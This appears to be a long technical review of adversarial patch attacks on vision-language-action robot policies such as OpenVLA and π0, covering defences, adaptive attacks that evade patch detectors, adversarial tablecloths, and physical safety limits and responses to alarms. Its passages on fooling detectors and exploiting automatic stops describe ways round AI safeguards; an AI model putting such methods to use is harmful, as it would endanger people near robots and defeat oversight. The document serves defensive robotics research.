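### Trying to fool the check on the robot's arm

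The consistency check compares the robot arm's position in the encoder's representation with its position according to the joint angles. Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the check. Both used variants of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite.

In one test, the attacker knew that the defence relies on the arm's representation and added a penalty for disturbing it. With a small penalty, the patch still distorted the arm's features and made most episodes fail. With a large penalty, the features stayed closer to normal, but the patch did little more harm than random noise.

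In the other test, the attacker knew the whole detection method and penalized the discrepancy score itself. The outcome was similar. A weak penalty left the patch harmful but easy to detect, while a strong one made it harder to detect but only slightly more harmful than a random pattern. Jiahao Wang and colleagues report these results as curves, without listing the rates.

This is good evidence that UADA needs to disturb the arm's representation to work well. An attacker could still benefit from evading detection, though, because even random patches harm OpenVLA. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experiments, a random patch raised its failure rate on Spatial from 14.2% to 35.8%. An attacker who avoids every alarm might still cause about one additional failure in every five episodes.

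Both attackers also kept UADA's goal and only added a restriction. Neither tried to change how the policy perceives an object without affecting the arm, or targeted the repair step. An attacker might accept setting off the alarm if the repair then blocked the tiles that show the carrot.

### Adaptive tests that are still missing

Each defence needs a test aimed at its own weak point:

- For SARF and APFT, another group should re-optimize several kinds of patch against the trained encoders. Zhang, Yin and colleagues list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.
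- For fine-tuned policies with two cameras, the attacker should optimize both patches together.
- For the consistency check, the attacker should target objects instead of the arm, and should optimize against detection and repair as one system. The tests should also cover π0 and the Long suite, where detection was weakest for OpenVLA.
- For RECLAIM, the attacker should know how it selects regions and edits. RECLAIM chooses among discrete options, so gradients may be of little use, and the test should include a search that only observes the resulting actions.
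- For CertVLA, the useful tests are whether an attacker can make the robot lose its certificate in most episodes, and what happens when a patch exceeds the size limit.

### Patches that the training did not include

An attacker who does not know a defence's parameters can also defeat it by using a kind of patch the defence was not trained on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared two trained versions of OpenVLA under EDPA and AGSD, an attack that mainly targets attention. The undefended policy failed in every episode under both attacks.

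| Training | Goal: EDPA | Goal: AGSD | Long: EDPA | Long: AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| SARF | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| Fine-tuning, transferred from other tasks | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SARF, transferred from other tasks | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

Training on EDPA patches gives almost no protection against AGSD. The training loss measures the total change in the encoder's output, so it can be small even if the few remaining changes are the ones that attract attention. Transferring the defence to another task doesn't fix this, because the transferred update protects against the same attacks as the original update.

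SARF appears to generalize much better, but the comparison is uneven. AGSD draws attention to the patch and also disturbs image features and their match with the instruction, the two effects EDPA is designed to produce. Training against AGSD therefore already covers something like EDPA, while training on EDPA patches includes no attack on attention. The better evidence for SARF comes from UADA and UPA, which target the robot's movements. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured average failure rates of 26.8% and 26.0% under those patches, close to the rate without any patch, though they apparently reused patches.

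The table may also mix two kinds of test. Five of the six values that the transfer study gives for SARF, including those without a patch, match the original SARF paper to the last decimal, so they are probably the same measurements rather than a retest. If so, the AGSD patch used against SARF was re-optimized, although the transfer study describes its patches as fixed by default. This would make SARF's result more impressive, but it would also mean that nobody has reproduced it yet.

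### Does π0 resist patches better?

The choice of attack also affects how robust an undefended policy seems. π0 refines random noise into movements, a method called flow matching, and it has often done better under attack than policies that output action tokens. The following averages over the four LIBERO suites show how much this depends on the attack:

| Attack on undefended π0 | Success without attack | Success under attack |
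|---|---|---|
| EDPA, patch made on Spatial only | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| Transferable patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 92.0% | 76.3% |
| EDPA, tests by Yin and Zhang | 85.5% | 53.9% |
| VASA | 85.5% | 37.4% |
| VLA-Hijack | 92.0% | 21.3% |

The rows with 92.0% come from Jiahao Wang and colleagues, and the others from Yin and Zhang. VLA-Hijack cuts π0's success rate to less than a quarter of normal, though π0 would look fairly safe if judged by the first two attacks alone. Jiahao Wang and colleagues conclude that π0 is still vulnerable to transferable patches and that two of their attacks transfer poorly to it. Flow matching may make some searches harder, but these results give no reason to treat it as a defence.

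### Patches that look natural

Many purification programs and detectors look for odd textures, sharp edges or unusual features. DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, undermines them by using an image generator to make the patch resemble an ordinary picture. The attacker can use the policy's parameters, or only the actions the policy returns for submitted images.

DURA made OpenVLA fail in every LIBERO episode when it had access to the model's parameters. The failure rate averaged 86.0% with access only to the actions, or 79.3% for patches made with a version of OpenVLA trained on real footage. OpenVLA fails in 23.5% of episodes without a patch and in 39.5% with the ordinary picture from which the search starts, so most of the harm comes from optimizing the picture. DURA caused 100% failure with either kind of access on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

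An attacker who sees only the policy's actions needs about 205,000 queries per patch at the default setting. In a comparison of smaller budgets, a sixteenth as many queries still produced a failure rate of 49%. This attack is feasible for someone who has the same model, but not for someone who can only watch the robot. A company that runs its policy on a remote server could limit queries, which would weaken the attack without ruling it out.

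DURA can steer the robot towards a chosen action as well as make it fail. In a demonstration, a real Franka arm stopped while the printed patch was in view, resumed its task once the patch was gone, and stopped again when the patch returned. The main text gives no success rate over repeated physical trials. It assesses how natural the patches look with six image-quality measures, which don't directly test whether people would notice a patch.

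*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that DURA remains effective against common defences that transform the input image, but its main text gives no numerical results for these defences. It does not report tests against adversarial fine-tuning, the consistency check or CertVLA. CertVLA's proof should still hold as long as the patch fits the size limit. The effectiveness of adversarial fine-tuning is harder to predict because its training patches start as noise.

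Even noisy patches differ enough from one another that a detector relying on appearance can fail on some of them. Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested LGS, which looks for abrupt changes in brightness. It perfectly separated VLA-Hijack patches on π0 from clean images, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its average AUROC for one of the patches made against OpenVLA was 0.379, worse than guessing.

### Tablecloths and object surfaces

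Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, put the pattern on a tablecloth measuring 60 by 40 centimetres, under the objects that the robot handles. They optimized it with OpenVLA-OFT on four tasks from the Spatial suite, then used the same cloth against π0 and π0.5 in all four suites. The experiments took place in simulation:

| Scene | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Plain cloth | 75.8% | 92.8% |
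| Cloth with a random pattern | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Optimized cloth | 13.3% | 49.0% |

The random-pattern control accounts for 44% of the total loss for π0 but only 17% for π0.5. On Long, even the plain-cloth control lowered π0's success from 79% to 43%. π0.5 sometimes failed by putting the wrong object in the basket, such as a milk carton instead of the ketchup.

The cloth breaks several assumptions, starting with patch size. It typically fills 12% to 24% of the external camera's image and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's, while the 38-pixel limit in CertVLA's experiments corresponds to 2.9% of the image. A mask large enough to cover the cloth would hide the whole work area. Fine-tuning has so far also used much smaller patches, so it may not prepare a policy for a pattern that surrounds every object.

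Purification has a similar problem because the objects stand on the cloth, so a program would have to repaint the cloth without damaging the objects' outlines. A cloth that fills 41% of the image covers about 105 of 256 tiles, and the consistency check blocks tiles one at a time, so its repair would either be slow or reach its limit before blocking them all.

The robot also cannot rely on one camera being unaffected, because both cameras see the cloth. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this by giving each simulated camera its own version of the scene. With the plain cloth in both views, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of Object episodes. The optimized cloth lowered this to 88% when only the external camera saw it, 75% when only the wrist camera did, and 34% when both did. The combined loss of 64 points was nearly twice the sum of the separate losses (10 and 23 points). This makes the missing test of a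 joint attack on the fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT more worrying, since two patches optimized separately may not fully exploit this interaction.

*RefCloth* tests no defence in its main text. It also leaves tests on real fabric, with folds and changing light, to future work, so the attack may have less effect on a physical robot.

The object textures in *Tex3D*, by Chen and colleagues, violate the assumption that a program can remove the attack and leave the object. But these attacks are harder to carry out, since Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the attacker must alter the object itself and may need to search for a new texture for each new object. Of the defences described so far, only CertVLA has reported results against textures.

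### What a convincing evaluation must include

No published test covers every possible attack, but the results above suggest some minimum requirements:

- A patch re-optimized against the complete defended system, with at least as much computation as the attack on the undefended one. Without this, fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT would seem to succeed in 85.2% of Long episodes under attack instead of 43.8%.
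- Several kinds of attack, including some that the defence did not train on, with the worst result reported separately. OpenVLA fine-tuned on EDPA patches averages 31.6% on Goal over EDPA and AGSD, but an attacker would choose AGSD and leave it with 2.8%.
- Evidence that the attacker's search works, for example a curve of success against patch size for the defended policy. APFT's failure rate of 25.9% under a re-optimized patch is hard to interpret without one.
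- Harmless controls of the same size and in the same place. A plain tablecloth cost π0 36 points on Long before anyone had optimized a pattern.
- Attacks on all cameras together. π0.5 kept at least 75% success when one camera saw the optimized cloth and 34% when both did.
- Long tasks. Re-optimization cost the fine-tuned policy 11 points on Goal and 41 on Long.
- Physical trials with a patch re-optimized for the defended robot. SARF's 65.0% on a real arm came from a patch made for a different encoder.
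- Attacks by people who did not design the defence, which requires publishing the defended model. The results for SARF and APFT come from overlapping teams, who also designed the attacks they used to test them.

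## If perception is fooled, how far do physical limits cap the harm?

No defence described so far stops every attack. When an attack gets through, the policy sends a wrong command, and the last place to prevent damage is between that command and the motors. Engineers can set limits there that don't rely on a camera. An attacker may then control the policy's commands, but the arm executes them only within those limits.

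### Limits that need no camera

The main limits of this kind are:

- Joint range. Sensors measure the angle of every joint, and the controller stops a joint before it passes a set angle. A metal block in the joint can do the same without software.
- Workspace. The controller uses the joint angles to calculate where the gripper and elbow are, and keeps them inside a fixed region, for instance above the table top and below head height.
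- Speed. The controller monitors how fast the joints and the gripper move, and stops the arm if they exceed a cap.
- Force and torque. Torque sensors or the motors' electric current show how hard the arm is pushing. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early systems that recognized a collision from differences in the current and then stopped the robot.
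- Stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while the safety system triggers a protective stop by itself.

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), covers these functions. It also covers a restart interlock, which keeps the robot still after a stop until someone resets it.

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) lists typical settings for a UR10e, the arm model that Wang and colleagues attacked with UADA. On the second most restrictive safety setting, the tool may move at up to 0.75 metres per second and push with up to 120 newtons, about the weight of 12 kilograms. The arm must also be able to stop within 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres.

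Physical limits have to run outside the policy, because an attacker who controls the policy's output would also control any limit inside it. OpenVLA's output format restricts how far a single action can move the gripper, but a patch can make the policy repeat the largest step in the same direction until the arm hits something. Training a policy to move gently protects even less, because the policy learned to move that way from images like the ones the attacker alters.

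Safety engineers already apply this principle to conventional robot programs. For contact-force measurements, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, tells engineers to disregard any speed or force limit that is not a designated safety function. They must switch such limits off or assume the highest speed and force the robot can reach. By that rule, engineers would have to assume that a robot with a VLA policy moves as fast as its safety controller allows, however carefully the policy usually moves it.

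Safety functions must hardly ever fail. *What are the most important changes?*, an interview from the automation company KEBA, lists a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one of the accepted minimum levels in the 2025 edition. That is about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation. 500 full-length episodes on LIBERO's Long suite amount to less than four hours of robot time, so the usual tests are far too short to show that a neural network is this reliable.

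### Changing a command as little as possible

The simplest way to enforce a boundary is to stop the arm when it gets there, but a fast arm would overshoot and the task would end. A filter built on a control barrier function slows the arm gradually instead. Engineers first define the safe set, using a function h that is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. For a flat boundary, h can simply be the remaining distance. The filter then requires

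rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where the gain γ sets how quickly the arm may use up that distance. If the arm approaches the boundary at speed v, then h shrinks at speed v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ γ × h

Suppose the gripper is 5 centimetres from the boundary and the gain is 2 per second. The gripper may then approach at no more than 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 metres per second. At 1 centimetre, the cap is 0.02 metres per second. A gripper that always approaches at the cap halves its distance to the boundary about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches it.

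Many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

safe command = the command u that minimizes ‖u − policy's command‖² and satisfies the condition

If the policy commands 0.30 metres per second towards the boundary and 0.20 along it, the filter cuts the first speed to 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged. If the policy commands only 0.06 towards the boundary, or any speed away from it, the filter changes nothing. The condition applies to the filter's output, so the protection is the same whether or not the policy is under attack.

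The filter also has to run often enough. At 0.10 metres per second, the arm moves half a centimetre in 0.05 seconds, and the filter then calculates a lower speed cap from the new distance. If the filter ran only once per 0.4-second action chunk, the arm could cover 4 of the 5 centimetres to the boundary before the next check. With a 0.6-second chunk, it would cross the boundary. The filter should therefore check each action in a chunk just before the arm executes it.

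A real arm also needs room to brake. The calculation above assumes the arm can change speed instantly, but one that slows steadily from 0.75 metres per second to a stop in 0.3 seconds travels another 11 centimetres. Engineers have to set the boundary that much further from whatever it protects, or use a more complicated condition that includes acceleration.

### How fast may the arm move near a person?

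A fixed boundary gives little protection to someone who has to reach into the workspace. For robots near people, engineers use power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it below the level that hurts or injures. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopts these limits unchanged. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 adults that measured the pressure at which pain began at 29 points on the body. According to DGUV, the force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of slight injuries.

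The limits are forces, but a controller has to know which speeds are safe before contact happens. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass m_H, and the spring represents the skin and flesh. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives this speed as m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is

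½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

All of this energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

What happens after that moment doesn't matter for the limit, because the force has already peaked.

Suppose the arm comes down on a hand that is resting on a table. The hand can't move away, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass, and μ equals m_R. Svarny and colleagues work out this case for the UR10e. Its moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms, and ISO/TS 15066 counts half of that plus any load, which gives 15 kilograms for an empty gripper. The hand has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 140 newtons for lasting pressure. DGUV lists the same two values. The result is

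v_max = 140 / √(75,000 × 15) = 0.13 metres per second

If the contact is brief and does not trap the hand, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons and the speed limit to 0.26 metres per second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same speed for this arm and defines brief contact as the first half second.

The robot can move much faster if the forearm it hits is free to swing away. For the forearm, DGUV lists a limit of 160 newtons for lasting pressure and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, and Zanella and colleagues give an effective mass of 2 kilograms. With the force limit doubled for brief contact, the formula permits 1.2 metres per second, or 0.41 if something holds the forearm in place. For the face, DGUV's limit is 65 newtons, even for brief contact. DGUV recommends keeping the robot away from people's heads altogether, which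 is one of the main uses of a workspace limit.

A force sensor can't replace the speed limit, because it reacts too late. In the spring model of the hand example, force peaks about 22 milliseconds after contact, while the UR10e's setting allows 300 milliseconds for stopping. At that setting's top speed of 0.75 metres per second, the formula gives a peak of about 800 newtons, nearly three times the limit for brief contact. The 120-newton cap on the tool's force would still limit how hard the arm keeps pressing afterwards.

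The formula is only a rough guide. Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e down onto a measuring device at many positions and found that the force at a given speed could more than double from one position to another. They fitted a model that matched their measurements to within 7%. At the supposedly safe speed of 0.26 metres per second, their model predicts about 480 newtons low near the robot's base and about 180 newtons high up at the far end of the tested area. The official formula gives about 280 newtons everywhere. A company that relies on the formula alone may run the robot too fast in some places and slower than necessary in others.

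Most such methods also assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that switch to a different rule when people are far enough away. Such a system has to detect people reliably, or an attacker could make the robot speed up when someone is close. Laser scanners and light curtains, which DGUV lists among conventional protective devices, can detect someone approaching without interpreting a camera image.

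### Filters tested with VLA policies

Researchers have mostly used control barrier functions with VLA policies to prevent collisions with objects. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented the first such filter, AEGIS, which they placed after an unmodified policy. AEGIS encloses the gripper and one obstacle in ellipsoids and defines the barrier function h as the gap between them. Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path.

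Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to protect obstacles from the wrist and forearm too. The extended filter uses five ellipsoids along the arm and tracks the obstacle if it moves. Agarwal also reran AEGIS on the same episodes. All the tests below used π0.5, with 1,600 episodes per filter for still obstacles. An episode counts as a collision if the arm moves the obstacle by more than a millimetre.

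| Test | Filter | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, still obstacles | None | 82.9% | 57.8% | – |
| Original, still obstacles | AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% | – |
| Rerun, still obstacles | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| Rerun, still obstacles | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Rerun, still obstacles | Five ellipsoids | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Average of six motion conditions | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
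| Average of six motion conditions | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Average of six motion conditions | Five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

(One of the six motion conditions has a stationary obstacle, as a control.)

The second group measured almost the same collision rate for AEGIS as the original study, and few of the patch defences have had a result reproduced this closely. Task success rose by 5 points in the rerun, compared with 10 in the original. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer collisions, because a knocked-over obstacle often hides the target. But on the Long suite, AEGIS lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy may not recover.

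A filter can also prevent a collision while the robot still fails its task. With five ellipsoids and a stationary obstacle whose estimated position stayed fixed, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided collisions but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. That trade-off is good for a robot near people or fragile objects, but success rates alone would not show it.

AEGIS adds much less delay than most other defences. It takes 0.36 milliseconds per step on an RTX 4090. On a laptop processor, the version with five ellipsoids takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps, while π0.5 takes 177 milliseconds per query on the same computer. Naming and finding the obstacle takes another 1.6 seconds, once, at the start.

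Agarwal also tested a small SO-101 arm on four placement tasks in which a person moved an obstacle, either a bottle or a box, by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it. The reduction in contacts is probably real, but the difference in completed placements could easily be due to chance.

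In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extend protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success was also higher than with the unfiltered π0.5. They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

Another approach trains the policy itself to avoid danger. SafeVLA uses reinforcement learning, penalising the policy for unsafe behaviour as it practises. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that these penalties usually apply to the expected total cost of an episode, so some violations remain or the policy becomes too cautious. It instead trains a separate network to estimate when the robot is close to an unsafe state, and teaches the policy to recover there before pursuing the task. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57%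 on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 points. But both methods store the caution in the policy's parameters, where an attack on the camera image may override it.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Agarwal tested a policy with an adversarial patch in view, so their results show how well a filter corrects a policy's ordinary mistakes. A patch might push the arm towards an obstacle much more persistently, and it might also mislead the filter.

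### When the filter needs a camera too

The word "filter" covers programs with very different inputs:

| Limit | What it measures | Can a printed pattern mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range, speed, torque | Joint sensors, motor current | No |
| Workspace boundary, known fixed objects | Joint sensors and a stored map | No, but the map may be out of date |
| AEGIS and the five-ellipsoid filter | Joint sensors, colour images and depth | Possibly, when they identify or track the obstacle |
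| SafeVLA, ShieldVLA | The policy's own images | Possibly, like any other part of the policy |

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper clear of the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the program has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. A vision-language model names the single most critical obstacle, a detector finds that object in the image, and a depth camera measures its shape. A label with a false name could disrupt the vision-language model's choice, and an adversarial patch could disrupt the detector. The depth measurement is probably harder to fake with a flat sheet, but it is of little use if the program measures the wrong object.

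Even without an attacker, the model gave a plausible but wrong name in 6 of 624 episodes in one of Agarwal's tests, and the filter protected the wrong object. Small errors in position do less damage. When Agarwal shifted the obstacle's ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 millimetres it kept 73%. An attacker would therefore gain more from making the filter protect the wrong object than from slightly shifting its position estimate.

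*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's own attention to guide the filter. Attacks such as AGSD are designed to pull that attention onto a patch, so the policy and its filter could fail together. With an independent camera and detector, an attacker would at least have to fool two systems.

Even when Agarwal gave the five-ellipsoid filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, 14.4% of episodes ended in a collision. This may be partly because the elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids and the filter only approximates how the joints will carry out a command. If no command satisfies all its conditions, the filter executes the policy's original command and records the problem, although stopping would usually be safer. An attacker who could steer the arm into a position where this happens would therefore disable the protection.

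Camera-based filters are still worth having, because only they can protect a glass that someone has just put on the table. But they should operate inside fixed limits on speed, force and workspace that don't depend on the filters.

### Harm within the limits

Physical limits cap some kinds of harm, whatever the cameras report. If the joint sensors and safety controller work, the arm stays in its allowed region and within its speed and force limits. That rules out erratic, full-speed swings.

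Physical limits don't rule out harmful actions that are slow and gentle. A robot can pour a glass of water over a laptop at five centimetres per second. It can hand someone the wrong medicine with the same movement it would use for the right one. In both cases, every joint angle, speed and force is normal, and the harm comes from what the object is or where its contents go.

Even the limits meant for contact do not protect against a sharp tool, because the damage depends on pressure. DGUV lists a limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre for the back of one hand. For a point with an area of one square millimetre, that allows only 1.9 newtons instead of 140. In the hand-on-table example, the safe speed would fall from 0.13 metres per second to about 2 millimetres per second. Speed and force settings chosen for an empty gripper are therefore dangerous once a patch makes the robot pick up a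 knife instead of a spoon.

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots raised the same problem, asking whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. ISO responded in 2025 by no longer calling robots collaborative. A company can validate only the whole application, including the tool, the objects and the task. This is awkward for VLA policies, whose main attraction is handling objects and tasks nobody specified in advance.

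The standard also excludes many of the places where people would like to use such robots. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) does not apply to household products, healthcare or service robots that the public can approach, and it does not cover hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as acids. A robot that fetches medicine or window cleaner at home could stay within every force limit in the standard and still pose dangers that the standard doesn't address.

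Some researchers try to add semantic rules to the safety layer. *Your Model Already Knows* cites an earlier barrier filter that enforces such rules, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate written safety rules into formal logic. The survey places RoboGuard in a slow reasoning loop, separate from the fast geometric checks. Both approaches depend on identifying objects correctly. A rule against holding liquids over electronics fails if a patch hides the laptop, and a rule about handling acid fails if a label makes the system identify the acid as water.

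Engineers can sometimes replace a rule that depends on recognizing objects with one that limits motion. For example, the controller could prevent the gripper from tilting more than 30 degrees unless it is above the sink. This rule would need only the joint angles, so a patch could no longer make the robot pour water over a laptop on the desk. But the robot also couldn't pour tea at the table, and a laptop beside the sink would still be at risk. For medicines, the safest measure may be to lock away any that the robot should never fetch. Such measures work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

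### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from a patch detector means that the camera image may be wrong, so the robot's response should not depend on that image. The safety controller can choose between several responses using the joint sensors alone:

- Stop. This suits most work with light, cool objects, such as moving a carrot.
- Hold. The arm stays still but the motors keep their power, so the gripper doesn't drop what it is carrying. ISO lists monitored standstill as a separate safety function.
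- Slow down. In the spring model, peak force is proportional to speed, so a quarter of the speed means a quarter of the force. The policy also gets more images per centimetre, which helps if the patch is in view only briefly.
- Retreat. The arm slowly retraces the joint positions it recorded over the last few seconds. That path was free a moment ago, but a person may have reached into it since, so the force limits have to stay active.
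- Call a person. Someone can look at the scene, remove the patch and decide whether to continue. This is the only response on the list that can deal with a wrong label, but it takes time and someone has to be available.

Stopping is the usual default, but it can make things worse. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped. DGUV therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A robot that freezes while tilting a kettle keeps pouring, and one that freezes with a pan over a flame may start a fire. An arm helping to support a heavy load can't simply let go.

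The right response therefore depends on the stage of the task, and designers should decide it in advance. For instance, if the gripper is tilted when the alarm sounds, the controller could turn it upright and then hold position. If the force sensors show sustained contact, the controller could back the gripper away. The policy shouldn't make this choice, because it may be acting on the attacker's image. Agarwal names safe fallback behaviours as future work, so there is little test evidence on which response is best.

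An attacker can also exploit any automatic stop. In the DURA experiment, a patch made a real arm stop whenever the patch was in view. If a defence stops the robot at every alarm, an attacker could get the same result with much less effort. Horiba and colleagues' detector flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, so an attacker could trigger it without optimizing a patch. If a person needed three minutes to inspect and restart the robot, showing it a sheet of random noise ten times an hour would waste half of its working time.

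Frequent stops can also wear down operators. After twenty alarms in a day, many of them false, an operator may restart the robot without looking or raise the detector's threshold. The attacker could then switch to a patch that does real damage. Letting the robot resume automatically once the patch is gone saves the operator's time but gives the attacker a new attempt after every pause.

A graded response would limit the damage. The robot could slow down at the first alarm, hold if the alarm persists, and move to a resting position after several alarms within a few minutes, staying there until someone has seen the images that caused them. The attacker could still prevent the robot from working, but that is tolerable for many household tasks.

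Stopping is less tolerable when a robot's task can't safely wait. An attacker who knows the robot will stop could reveal the patch just as the arm lifts a pan of hot oil, and use the stop itself to cause harm. For such tasks, the controller needs a safe way to finish or undo the current step without a camera, such as putting the pan down on a fixed stand whose position it has stored. If there is no such way, a person should stay within reach while the robot does that part of the work.
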